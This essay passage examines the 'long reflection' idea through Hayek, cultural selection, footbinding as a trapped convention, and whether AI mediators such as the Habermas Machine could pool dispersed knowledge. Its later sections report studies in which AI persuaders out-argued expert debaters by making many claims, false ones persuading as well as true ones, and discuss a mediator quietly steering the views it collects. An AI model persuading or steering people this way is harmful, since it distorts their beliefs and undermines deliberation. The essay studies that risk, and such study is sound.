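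Communities might judge ways of living by migration, imitation, economic growth or survival. MacAskill favours migration. He writes in *What We Owe the Future* that when people move from one society to another, it is at least some evidence that the second is better for those who moved. He denies that faster growth or higher fertility makes a society morally superior.

One critic of the long reflection thinks it would need harder tests than this. Rulers who misunderstand the world suffer for it in war, as firms that misjudge their customers do in commerce. If a long reflection removed war, limited population and stopped expansion, ideas could spread because they were enjoyable, made people look virtuous or could be used to shame anyone who disagreed. And if the economy stopped growing, people could gain only at one another's expense, so they would have a strong motive to invent moral arguments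 for taking a larger share. The critic believes universities already have this problem more than businesses do, because academics depend on their peers' opinion of them.

The critic's historical example is Japan, which largely closed itself to the world from the 1630s to the 1850s and, in the critic's view, made no great advance. This is unfair. The mathematician Seki Takakazu worked out determinants there in 1683, about ten years before Leibniz did, and the country had two centuries of peace.

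A more serious difficulty is that practical pressure may not reward moral insight. Generals lose battles when they misjudge the enemy's strength, but they may win while being wrong about whether the war is just. Competition between plantations rewarded owners who made enslaved people work harder. The critic anticipates this reply and argues that engineering and trade teach people to follow an argument and accept unwelcome facts, which also helps them in moral philosophy. This training may help, but people who had it also ran the slave trade. The critic's argument shows at most that a long reflection should keep some practical work going, and neither Ord nor MacAskill has proposed that 10 billion people do nothing but philosophy.

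The critic makes a better point about migration. Young adults might move from a society where people raise many children to a slightly happier one next door where nobody raises any. The childless society would then rank higher on migration, even though it would die out without its neighbour. More generally, people may flock to a society because it makes itself pleasant by taking from others.

MacAskill also suggests that international rules might have to limit each country's population so that none could dominate the rest. The critic points out that a country at its limit could no longer admit anyone, so the figures would not reflect how attractive it became.

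Even without such limits, migration mostly reflects the judgement of people who can afford to move, and they may move for higher wages or to join relatives. Animals and future generations cannot choose where to live. Imitation has similar faults. A poor country may copy a rich one's working hours and miss what made it rich, and it is more likely to copy what is easily seen than how people there treat their parents.

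It might be more informative to ask whether people who have lived both ways would go back. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794 and restored it in 1802. In Saint-Domingue, people who had been free for less than ten years fought Napoleon's army, won, and founded Haiti. That is unusually clear feedback, but former masters had also lived both ways, and many of them would gladly have gone back, so someone has to decide whose reaction counts. Anderson argues that everyone affected should help design the experiment and interpret its results, because this makes people more likely to correct the biases of the powerful. That would give a forum a useful role, although its members would need some moral views before they could judge the results fairly.

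### Does survival show that a culture is good?

Robin Hanson, who criticized the long reflection in 2021, has since taken up the idea that cultures improve only if bad ones fail. In *More Fatal Conceits* he questions Hayek's trust in inherited rules. Hanson points out that cultural evolution also produced governments that restrict markets and the modern interest in socialism. Hayek could not consistently treat whatever evolved as wise and also treat these developments as mistakes. Hanson thinks Hayek was really relying on economic theory and on the wealth of capitalist countries.

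Hanson worries about features of culture that only large groups can change, such as what a society expects of parents. He argues that over the last few centuries these features have become less varied, selection among them has weakened, and both culture and its surroundings have changed faster. A village with disastrous customs might once have starved while its neighbours survived, whereas a rich country can keep harmful customs for generations. If most countries share those customs, there are few others to compare them with, so cultures can drift into decay without anyone noticing. Hanson doubts that people can reason their way out of this, since the usual kinds of rational analysis have done badly at changing morals while keeping cultures adaptive.

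A forum whose conclusion guided the whole of civilization would reduce variety further. It would also use the method Hanson trusts least. But he judges morals by whether they are adaptive, meaning roughly whether they help a culture last and spread. As with Hayek's inherited rules, being adaptive doesn't make them right. A culture could spread by forbidding women to do anything except raise children.

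Survival still matters, since a culture that dies out can't go on doing good. But it is better understood as a requirement for any acceptable way of life than as a measure of how good that way of life is. Stronger selection would also cause more suffering, because cultures fail through famine, conquest or a slow loss of members. Mill wanted people to be able to learn from experiments that harmed nobody else, and this sort of selection would not meet that condition.

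Settling empty star systems would bring back variety without conquest. The critic who worried about stagnation similarly concludes that humanity should reflect while it expands rather than beforehand. But the partly connected students did well because they eventually visited each other. A message takes more than four years to reach the nearest star and roughly 100,000 years to cross the galaxy, ten times as long as MacAskill's period of reflection. Settlers could try a vast number of ways of life, but most would hear about the others' mistakes far too late to avoid them.

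## When are local and inherited practices wrong?

A community can keep making a mistake long after its members have noticed it. In *Ending Footbinding and Infibulation*, the political scientist Gerry Mackie (1996) cites an 1865 report by a missionary that some Chinese parents thought it useless to bind their daughters' feet but did it anyway so that the girls could marry well. Anyone who judged the custom by how many families followed it would have wrongly concluded that these parents approved of it.

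Hayek, Scott and Oakeshott all gave reasons to respect practices that nobody can fully justify. The best case against deferring to such practices is that they can spread and last for reasons unrelated to whether they are good for people.

### Why do harmful customs last?

Some conservatives defend inherited morals by arguing that cultural selection eliminates customs that harm a group, so a norm that has lasted for centuries probably does some good. The philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell reply in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that harmful norms can survive selection in several ways.

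Some norms outlive the conditions that made them useful. Herders in places without courts or police had reason to answer insults with violence, since a man who seemed weak might lose his animals. Buchanan and Powell think this explains why people in the American South, where many of the main settlers were herders, still respond more violently to insults than northerners do. Other norms spread because people copy whoever is famous, even on subjects the famous person knows nothing about.

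Norms can also last because they serve the powerful. Colonial governments designed criminal justice systems to protect their own property and control the population. After independence, new elites in many countries took over the same positions and kept these systems because they now benefited from them. Buchanan and Powell call such norms special interest adaptations. An animal's immune system attacks cancerous cells that harm the body as they multiply, but for most of history large societies had nothing comparable to restrain an elite. People at the bottom may come to accept the norms that harm them, partly because rebelling is dangerous and will probably fail.

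Hayek's account of inherited rules compares whole groups, so it largely leaves out how practices are selected within a group. A caste system, for example, could keep a few families rich for centuries while making their society as a whole poorer.

Conservatives also compare a society to a seamless web or a house of cards, in which changing one norm could bring down the rest. Buchanan and Powell answer that selection can improve one feature of a system only if that feature can change without disrupting everything else. If a society were that fragile, cultural evolution could never have improved it, and there would be no reason to expect its inherited norms to be wise.

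This argument shows that some norms must be separable from the rest, but not which ones. Buchanan and Powell accept that abandoning a norm can have unforeseen bad effects. Their example is the stigma against unmarried mothers, which is cruel but might leave women as a group better off in the long run if society gives unmarried mothers no support. They recommend contained experiments, such as legalizing gay marriage in a few places first, and point out that many of the disasters conservatives predicted never happened. They assume a broadly liberal outlook, so people who don't think freedom and welfare are the right tests of progress will dispute some of their examples.

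In *Moral Teleology* (2023), the philosopher Hanno Sauer finds some truth in the conservative argument, because nobody understands institutions well enough to redesign them wholesale. But he thinks the argument counts just as much against conservatives who want to restore old ways. Circumstances have changed, so bringing back a custom from a century ago is also social engineering, and the past they want to restore may be largely imaginary.

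Sauer also criticizes Buchanan and Powell, who think people extend moral concern to outsiders mainly when life is safe and prosperous. Sauer objects that this makes the conservatives right about the places where such concern matters most, since poor and violent societies would be the least able to develop it. He would rely on well-designed institutions instead of wider sympathy. Neither book discusses the long reflection, but it would begin only after humanity had become secure, which is when, on Buchanan and Powell's account, people are most willing to reconsider whom they exclude.

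### Can an unplanned order be unjust?

The lawyer Timothy Sandefur argues that Hayek described unplanned social order well but had no standard for judging what it produces. In his 2009 Cato Unbound essay, *The Light “Between the Lines” Is Doing All the Work*, he imagines a city of walled communities with different rules. Some beat their children, and others flog sailors. Hayek might expect better rules to win in the end, but Sandefur thinks this can happen only if unhappy members are free to leave. If one community locks its gates, anyone who orders it to open them is applying a principle of justice to every community that did not come from competition between them.

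In *Two Years Before the Mast* (1840), Richard Henry Dana described his horror when his captain flogged a sailor named Sam. The novelist D. H. Lawrence later defended the flogging as a natural event that the sailors understood and an idealist like Dana could not. Sandefur thinks Hayek's reverence for tradition leaves Hayek without a reply to Lawrence, though he doesn't accuse Hayek of favouring brutality.

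John Hasnas was one of two participants in the same exchange who tried to defend Hayek. In a response that Cato Unbound summarizes, he defines a spontaneous order as one with no final decision-maker. He values such orders because they leave more room for peaceful cooperation and tend to reduce coercion over time, though he concedes that they will always be "riddled with injustice". His defence works, but he judges spontaneous orders by how peaceful and free they are, which is the kind of outside standard that Sandefur says Hayek needs.

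In Cato Unbound's *Making Sense of Hayek on Spontaneous Order* (2009), the historian Bruce Caldwell suggests that Hayek may have been giving factual warnings about the effects of planning. If so, the knowledge objection is a prediction about how badly centralized moral deliberation would do, and it needs evidence. Caldwell compares North Korea with South Korea, but that is evidence about planned economies. Nobody has run a comparable test of centralized moral deliberation.

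Sandefur also doubts that planned and unplanned orders differ in principle. Changing a law can look like imposing a plan up close, but like one experiment among many from further away. One might therefore argue that a forum is part of the order Hayek admired. That argument would be weak if the forum guided the whole of civilization, because there would be no other experiments to compare it with.

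### How can a custom trap people who oppose it?

Chinese families began binding a girl's feet when she was about six to eight. They bent the four smaller toes under the foot, forced the sole towards the heel and kept the foot in tight bandages. This crippled her, and perhaps one girl in ten died. The custom seems to have started at the imperial court around the 10th or 11th century and spread down to all but the poorest. China's Manchu rulers tried to abolish it with severe penalties in 1665, but failed completely.

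Mackie explains its persistence as a convention, which people follow because they expect others to follow it. Parents believed that men would not marry a woman with natural feet, and men believed that such a woman would not be faithful. However the custom had started, these expectations were enough to keep it going. Suppose, for illustration, that a family's payoffs are as follows:

| | All other families bind | All other families have stopped |
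|---|---|---|
| This family binds | 6 | 8 |
| This family stops | 2 | 10 |

If every other family binds, a family that stops falls from 6 to 2, because its daughter, though she has healthy feet, may never marry. If all the families stopped, each would get 10. Binding can continue even if nobody is cruel or misinformed, because each family would lose by stopping first. This is true even if every family knows these figures and knows that the others know them.

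The way out is for enough families to stop together. Let *x* be the share of other families that have stopped, and suppose the payoffs change evenly as *x* rises:

payoff from binding = 6 + 2*x*

payoff from stopping = 2 + 8*x*

If half the families stop together, each of them gets 6, the same as before. Once more than two thirds have stopped, a family does better by stopping than by binding, so the rest have reason to follow. Between half and two thirds, a family that had stopped could still gain a little by going back to binding, so the group needs some way to hold its members to their promise.

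From 1874, reformers in China formed associations of parents who pledged not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. Each family that joined made it easier for the others' daughters to find husbands, and breaking a public pledge would have damaged a family's honour. The reformers also explained the harm that binding did and told people that the rest of the world did not bind girls' feet. If this information made binding worth 1 less and stopping worth 1 more, the tipping point would fall from two thirds of families to one third, and an association with half the families would become large enough to tip the others.

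In Tinghsien, a conservative rural area south of Beijing, the rate of footbinding was 99% in 1889 and still 94% in 1899. By 1919 it was zero. A custom that people were growing out of would probably have faded more gradually.

The anthropologist Hill Gates instead thinks foot-binding declined because factory goods replaced the textiles girls with bound feet had made at home. The women she surveyed almost never remembered hearing the reformers' message. Mackie replies that the reformers may have influenced villages indirectly and that the two explanations are compatible. Gates also found that families considered bound feet necessary for a proper marriage, so even if she is right, it would have been hard for one family to stop alone.

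### Did ending footbinding take a single forum?

Footbinding is evidence against simply leaving customs to evolve, because ending it required a joint commitment, and people have to talk to each other to make one. But only families whose children might marry one another needed to agree. One district could stop without waiting for the rest of China, and because its families also married into neighbouring districts, it could then help end the practice there.

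In 1998, Mackie learned that villagers in Senegal had invented the same kind of pledge to end female genital cutting, without having heard of his theory. Nearby villages discussed the idea and then devised their own pledges. This moral deliberation worked without any one body speaking for everyone.

Some conventions need a central decision. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right in 1967, every driver had to change at the same hour. A religious party in Pakistan once told the pious to drive on the right while everyone else stayed on the left, and withdrew the instruction within two weeks, after several serious accidents. By contrast, a few districts can change whom their children marry without a national decision.

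A forum that learned the lesson of footbinding might also misapply it. Efferson, Vogt and colleagues (2015), in *Female genital cutting is not a social coordination norm*, studied communities in Sudan. If families there were following a convention, almost all or almost none of the families in a community should cut their daughters. But the researchers found families who cut living next to families who didn't, as Quartz's *We don’t really know what motivates families to circumcise their daughters* reports. Sonja Vogt warned in a University of Zurich announcement that public declarations may only gather families who were already willing to stop. The researchers did not test pledges, as Charles Efferson told the journalist Rasha Dewedar, so their findings don't show that pledges fail.

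Other evidence suggests that some families are trapped in a practice they would rather end. In a 1980 survey of 70 female Somali university students, 60% wanted to abolish genital cutting, but 66% planned to have it done to their own daughters. Families may also differ in how many others must stop before they will. In an example from Colby News' *Beyond the Tipping Point*, one person would stop if half the community did, while another would wait for 70%. A pledge might then persuade part of a village but spread no further. Organizers would need to know which families were waiting for whom, and neighbours are more likely to know this than members of a distant forum.

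### Which choices cannot be left to local trial?

A village that regretted its pledge could go back to the old custom, but a group that released an engineered virus to wipe out mosquitoes could not recall it, and the virus would spread beyond the group's borders.

Having many independent decision-makers makes such choices more dangerous. Suppose 100 groups can release the virus, and each has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases it is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. A pledge by most of the groups would not solve the problem, because one group that refused to join could still release the virus. Footbinding, by contrast, could collapse once enough families had stopped.

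Sauer argues that societies tend to improve morally over time because they store what they learn in institutions, and that they can improve without knowing where they will end up. Even if he is right, a society cannot learn from a mistake that destroys it or correct one that it cannot undo.

Other choices are reversible but harm those who have no voice in local practice. When moral concern depends on what others can offer in return, people tend to leave out infants, future generations and most animals. If every community treated its animals cruelly, comparing communities would not show that anything was wrong.

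Even people who can speak may not recognize an injury that everyone around them shares. Mackie describes interviews with Sudanese women who had undergone infibulation, in which a midwife or relative cuts a girl's genitals and closes all but a tiny opening. When the interviewer asked about urinating, the women said it was normal. When she asked how long it took, they said about 15 minutes, which they also considered normal. They knew far more than she did about living with the custom, but they had nothing to compare it with.

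Mackie also describes belief traps, in which people never test a belief because they think testing it would be too dangerous. Some groups in Nigeria believed that a baby would die if its head touched its mother's clitoris during birth. Few parents who believed this would leave a daughter uncut to find out. Communities that hold such a belief may need to learn from outsiders who have never held it.

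MacAskill's *Viatopia* essay for Forethought gives a more general argument for common decisions. He thinks it is not enough to solve urgent problems one at a time, an approach that the writer Kevin Kelly calls protopianism and Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering. MacAskill expects the arrival of superintelligent AI to bring many huge problems at once, so people will have to decide which matter most. For example, they could speed up AI to cure diseases sooner, or slow it down and use the time to become wiser, safer and better at coordinating. Someone who only tackles the next urgent problem has no way to choose between these, and may prefer quick gains that do lasting damage.

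This is a good argument for deciding on priorities together, but a weaker one for seeking agreement on what is valuable. MacAskill compares humanity to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who can sensibly head for higher ground before they know where they want to go. But the adventurers can all see which ground is higher, whereas a patient whom faster AI might cure and a parent worried about the next century could accept the same facts and still disagree about how much delay is worthwhile.

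### What does each side have to concede?

Defenders of inherited practice can point out that both Hayek and Oakeshott allowed people to criticize a custom from within their own tradition. Chinese reformers did this when they explained the harm of footbinding in terms of Chinese culture, which already had a strict Confucian norm against mutilating the body. Hayek even thought that most cultural evolution depended on "some individuals breaking some traditional rules" (quoted in Perote-Peña, 2025, *F. A. Hayek’s Thinking in the Light of Evolutionary Science*).

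But a family that stopped footbinding on its own would get 2, and its neighbours would learn from its example to keep binding. Foreign missionaries also introduced the pledge and helped spread the news that other countries managed without the custom. Defenders of practice therefore have to concede that communities sometimes need organized deliberation and comparison with outsiders, and that a custom's age or popularity is not strong evidence in its favour.

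Their reply about practical knowledge is better. In a Chinese saying, a mother could not love both her daughter and her daughter's feet, so people knew that footbinding was painful long before the reformers arrived. Enslaved people likewise knew things about freedom that many abolitionists had missed. A forum could be right to condemn a practice and still choose a bad remedy if it didn't consult the people the practice harmed.

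A forum would also have powerful members of its own. In the 17th century, Catholic missionaries in Egypt forbade their converts to cut girls' genitals. Male converts refused to marry uncut women and went back to the Coptic Church. The Vatican then investigated, accepted a false claim about Egyptian women's anatomy, and ruled that cutting was justified because it helped women to marry. Though far from Egypt, it sided with the men whose departure had threatened its membership.

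Buchanan and Powell avoid suggesting that an elite should use their theory to guide humanity towards moral progress. Their account of how norms come to serve the powerful could apply as easily to a central forum for moral deliberation as to a caste system, and if there were only one forum, people could not compare it with a rival. Supporters of such a forum have to concede that its verdicts can be wrong, as the Vatican's was, or right but ineffective, like the Manchu ban on footbinding.

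Defenders of local practice still need some common decisions. Somebody has to stop a community from locking its members in, prevent any group from releasing a deadly virus, and protect those who can't speak for themselves. People can agree on much of this without agreeing about the good life, since a monk and a hedonist would both want to survive the virus.

Communities might not agree on which choices everyone must decide together. How parents raise children affects future people, who can't object, so a forum could claim authority over nearly everything on their behalf. But if each community could reject the forum's claims, one of them could release a virus. Federal countries usually send such disputes to a supreme court, which is part of the central government.

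## Could AI collect what people cannot report?

Many of a forum's limits come from its participants, who run out of time to listen, forget to mention what only they know, and die within a few decades. But MacAskill imagined participants far more intelligent than anyone today, and *For A Deep Reflection* would have AI do most of the work. Defenders of the long reflection can therefore argue that future AI systems will gather the knowledge that human forums miss. Economists, including Daron Acemoglu, have been asking a similar question about Hayek.

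### Does AI weaken the case against central planning?

Lange thought a fast computer would solve the problem Hayek raised. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig 2025) makes a more careful case, starting with why local control used to be better. In a chain of cafés, for example, a manager can learn what her neighbourhood likes to eat, but no contract can fully specify the effort this takes. If she owns the shop and its ovens, she keeps some of the benefit even if she falls out with headquarters, so she has more reason to make the effort. As long as nobody can transfer her knowledge to headquarters, the chain does better when she is the owner.

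Headquarters has an advantage too, because it can make the cafés' decisions fit together. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can process information about *K* of them. Let *λ* be the number by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and *α* the share of that effort's ordinary value that she could obtain without headquarters. If AI has made her knowledge transferable, central ownership does better in this model whenever

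*λ* > (*N* / *K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1) / (*N* − 1))

With 100 cafés and an *α* of 0.2, a headquarters that can process only ten cafés meets this condition if coordination makes effort about 12 times as valuable. If AI lets it process all 100, the required multiple falls to about 1.2.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think this shift began before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at its headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, bake and hand out free samples.

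Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that AI could also move decisions away from the centre. Headquarters also has tacit knowledge, for example about marketing and supply chains, and a restaurant owner who could get that knowledge from a good AI system might no longer need to belong to a chain. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this is possible, though they expect the benefits of coordination to favour centralization. Goldfarb also doubts that a model of firms supports sweeping conclusions about Hayek and socialism.

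The same could happen in a long reflection. A system that could explain a hospice nurse's skill to a forum could also explain moral philosophy to a village, which would then need the forum less. The model also assumes that headquarters and managers can measure the value of what they produce. But a forum with every fact about every way of life would still have to decide which facts counted in favour of each one.

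### Which parts of the problem are computational?

Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* criticizes optimists for treating different kinds of knowledge as one. The criticism is fair, but it also applies to people who say that AI could never solve the knowledge problem. That problem has several parts, and AI would help with some much more than others.

The quantity of text is a computing problem. If 10 billion people each wrote 65 words, they would produce 650 billion words, and developers already train language models on more text than that. A system could keep all the originals and search them, so a monk's remark would not have to survive nine rounds of summaries. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig concede that current language models struggle to learn rare facts, much as human groups neglect what only one member knows. Better training may fix this. But the forum would still need to work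 out whether an unusual remark was an insight or a mistake, and it could not do that by counting other people's remarks.

Tacit knowledge becomes a computational problem when people's behaviour reveals it and there is an independent way to check whether they were right. Cars now drive themselves, though Polanyi thought theory could never replace a driver's skill. Cosmos Institute accepts this but gives the harder example of a bank manager who senses that something is wrong with a borrower. A machine could train on recordings of their meetings, but the institute argues that someone must first decide what to record, perhaps the words but not the handshake, and that this decision already uses the judgement the machine is supposed to learn.

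The banking example makes the reply look stronger than it is. If handshakes matter, a machine that ignores them will approve loans that go bad, and the bank can add a camera. Hospice care has no equally clear sign of a mistake. A family's satisfaction is not a reliable one, because a good nurse sometimes tells a family what they don't want to hear. A machine could still learn a great deal by watching 100,000 nurses at once and then advise the forum for all 10,000 years, but it would copy the nurses' prejudices along with their skill.

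Some preferences don't exist until people have had the relevant experience. When Akio Morita of Sony launched the Walkman in 1979, the company's surveys had found no demand for a tape player that couldn't record. Cosmos Institute concludes that no amount of data about what consumers said they wanted would have produced the Walkman. That may be true, but Morita based his guess on watching people carry large stereos to the beach, and a machine could have made the same guess from the same evidence.

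Prediction is less useful for choices such as parenthood, where living with either option may lead a person to prefer it. A system might correctly predict that a woman would be glad of her choice whether or not she had children, but she could not learn from this which life was better.

Other knowledge comes only from trying something new. A future AI system might try to simulate a new way of life instead, but a crude simulation would mostly reproduce assumptions drawn from past societies. A very detailed one might contain conscious people, and the forum would then be running an experiment in living on subjects who had never agreed to it. AI could probably make many trials unnecessary by ruling out ways of life that would obviously fail, but relying on it to judge the rest would be risky.

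People may also distort what they report because they know how the forum will use it. If the forum planned to divide the galaxy according to how much each community cared about its way of life, every community would have a reason to exaggerate. Asking for rankings instead of strengths of feeling would help, but in the 1970s Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite separately proved that this can't remove the problem. If at least three options can win, any voting rule that doesn't leave the outcome to chance or to a dictator will sometimes reward a voter for misreporting, and more computing power can't change that. The forum could study people's behaviour instead, but people who knew this could change how they behaved, with help from their own AI advisers.

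### How does the Habermas Machine work?

One existing system already collects opinions and turns them into a common statement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe the Habermas Machine, which they built at Google DeepMind and named after Jürgen Habermas. Groups of about five people in the United Kingdom used it to discuss questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. For each question, they followed these steps:

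1. Each person privately wrote a paragraph giving an opinion, usually with reasons. The average length was 65 words.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements.
3. A second model predicted how each person would rank the drafts, judging from what that person had written.
4. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings. The researchers chose a rule that prevents several nearly identical drafts from splitting the vote.
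5. People ranked the leading drafts themselves and privately criticized the winner. The machine then used their criticisms to write new drafts, and they voted again.

The experiments involved 5,734 people. In 75 groups, one member acted as mediator and could earn a bonus for writing statements that the others liked. The others preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no more likely to include the minority's view. The mediators were not professionals, and neither they nor the machine revised their statements in this comparison.

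The criticisms seem to have been useful, since people preferred the revised statement to the first winning statement 64 to 68% of the time. Tessler and colleagues also placed opinions and statements on a line from agreement to disagreement to estimate how much each side had influenced the result. Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29% in the first statements and 36% in the revised ones.

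Agreement also rose by about eight points on average. The researchers measured it as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side, so a group split 80 to 20 scored 60 points. In one set of groups, the share of discussions in which everyone took the same side rose from 23% to 39%.

### Did the groups pool what they knew?

Agreement on a statement doesn't show that anyone learned what the others knew. Unlike Stasser and Titus with their student caucus, the researchers did not give each member a different fact and check whether the statement included it.

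A comparison suggests that new information was not the main cause of the agreement. In another 75 groups, people read and rated the full opinions that others in their group had written at the start, instead of statements from the machine, and their level of agreement did not change. If the facts in those opinions had been enough to bring people together, agreement should have risen in these groups too. The comparison isn't conclusive, because a clear statement may be easier to learn from than several separate paragraphs.

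The machine's design could even hinder the pooling of knowledge. In the earlier example, three townspeople all prefer plan B for looking after the old, although together they know more in favour of plan A. Each might mention two points for A while recommending B. A statement recommending A would be better supported, but the machine would predict that all three would dislike it, because each had recommended B. It would probably choose a statement for B, and since all three would be happy with that, the round of criticism might not expose the mistake. A better forum would list the facts people had mentioned before looking for a recommendation they could accept.

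The machine also does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, but it left out the expert testimony that such assemblies normally include. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, but we cannot tell from this result whether the members heard good reasons for changing their minds.

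### What have successors and critics added?

Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, propose a way to include far more people. A thousand residents would start at 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, then look for common ground among groups of ten tables, and finally among the ten groups. Anyone could inspect the statements at each level, which is an advantage over a single summary of a thousand opinions. But rare knowledge could disappear at any level, and Tessler and colleagues warn that simply seeking approval from larger groups might produce short, bland statements.

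The paper also admits that the machine relies on people being sincere, and that some users might learn to manipulate it. A weakness more relevant to the knowledge objection is that the model that predicts people's rankings may be less accurate for those who struggle to explain their views or don't write standard English. These are often the people whose knowledge Pennington expects a debate to miss. The proposed remedies include asking them follow-up questions and letting them correct the machine's predictions.

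Reading and writing still take people's time, however many opinions a mediator can handle. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. This would shorten the wait to speak, but a representative can use only what it has learned about the person. Taking part in a debate might remind a nurse of a patient she had never mentioned to anyone, but a representative debating in her place could not bring him up.

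Other critics question the machine's purpose. Palomo Hernández, in *Towards Automating Deliberation?*, argues that the machine gives too much weight to agreement, keeps participants apart, and reduces their role to writing and rating opinions. He also points out that a language model generated the questions and the researchers then screened them. In a long reflection, whoever chose the questions could determine which kinds of knowledge ever came up. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's related criticism that Habermas himself did not want deliberation organized around reaching consensus.

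The machine's makers have a partial answer, because a group statement can record a disagreement as well as hide one. It could record, for example, that the members all want fewer prisoners but disagree about how to achieve this. That would preserve more of what people think, but someone would still have to resolve the disagreement before civilization could act.

### Could a mediator change the views it collects?

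AI systems can be very persuasive. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI systems and people try to change the views of 6,923 participants, mostly on British policies. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and had time to prepare. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the debaters moved people an average of 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. In a separate test, AI also raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers.

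AI seems to have won by saying more. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate, and false claims were about as persuasive as true ones.

These systems had instructions to persuade, which a mediator would not have. But a mediator that helps people express tacit knowledge still has to suggest words for it. If the hospice nurse says only that it felt wrong to leave a patient, the mediator might ask whether she means that dying people have a right to company. She might agree because it sounds good, even though she had never thought of it that way. The forum would then record a belief in rights that came partly from the mediator.

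There is some evidence on whether the Habermas Machine steered people. In the virtual assembly, separate groups tended to move in the same direction on five of nine questions. Either good deliberation or a biased mediator could produce this pattern. Tessler and colleagues found no significant link between the side a group's statements leaned towards and the side its members moved to. This is reassuring, but they measured only how far each statement leaned towards one side, so they may have missed a slanted choice of reasons or wording.

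Most of the effect of a single conversation fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a long reflection would involve many more conversations, perhaps throughout people's lives. If everyone talked to the same system, it could spread the same mistake to all of them, and agreement among 10 billion people would be much weaker evidence that they had found a moral truth.

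A forum could slow its mediators down, but it would lose some of the speed that made AI attractive. It could also give different populations mediators from different developers, keep the populations apart for a time, and see whether they reached similar conclusions. That would be a sensible precaution, but the forum would have to give up having a single linked process, at least while it gathered the evidence.

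### Would enough intelligence answer the objection?

Someone who expects AI to collect this knowledge can reply that the knowledge objection describes limits of human beings, which AI may not share. Machines have already learned skills that experts thought nobody could teach them. A reader commenting on the Cosmos Institute essay predicts that machines will learn social reasoning too, and the results on persuasion make this more plausible. AI also only has to give a forum more of the relevant knowledge than scattered communities would use by themselves. And if MacAskill was right in 2018 that moral truths are a priori, a forum mostly needs reasoning ability.

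Cosmos Institute answers that optimists keep imagining a more powerful system and then ask their critics to prove it impossible. This complaint is reasonable against plans for the next few years but less persuasive against a proposal that allows 10,000 years. A better reply doesn't depend on what AI will be unable to do.

One reply is that intelligence helps people use evidence, but some moral evidence has to come from living. A superintelligent system in 1800 that had read every plantation ledger and heard from every enslaved person could have known that slavery was wrong, and it might have predicted that freed people in Jamaica would want their own land. But some of what their grandchildren came to value depended on growing up free and on choices that nobody had yet made. If values formed this way are part of what makes a life good, the system could have given good advice about emancipation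 but could not have finished the moral inquiry beforehand.

Someone who thinks moral truths are a priori will reject that last step and say the grandchildren merely discovered what had always been good for them. This disagreement is about where moral knowledge comes from, so more computing power won't settle it.

AI systems might eventually gain practical knowledge by taking part in ways of life. But a system that spent a century among monks would learn different things from one that spent it among traders, and if the two were near different stars, messages between them would take years. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect such delays to keep some decisions local even in an economy run entirely by AI.
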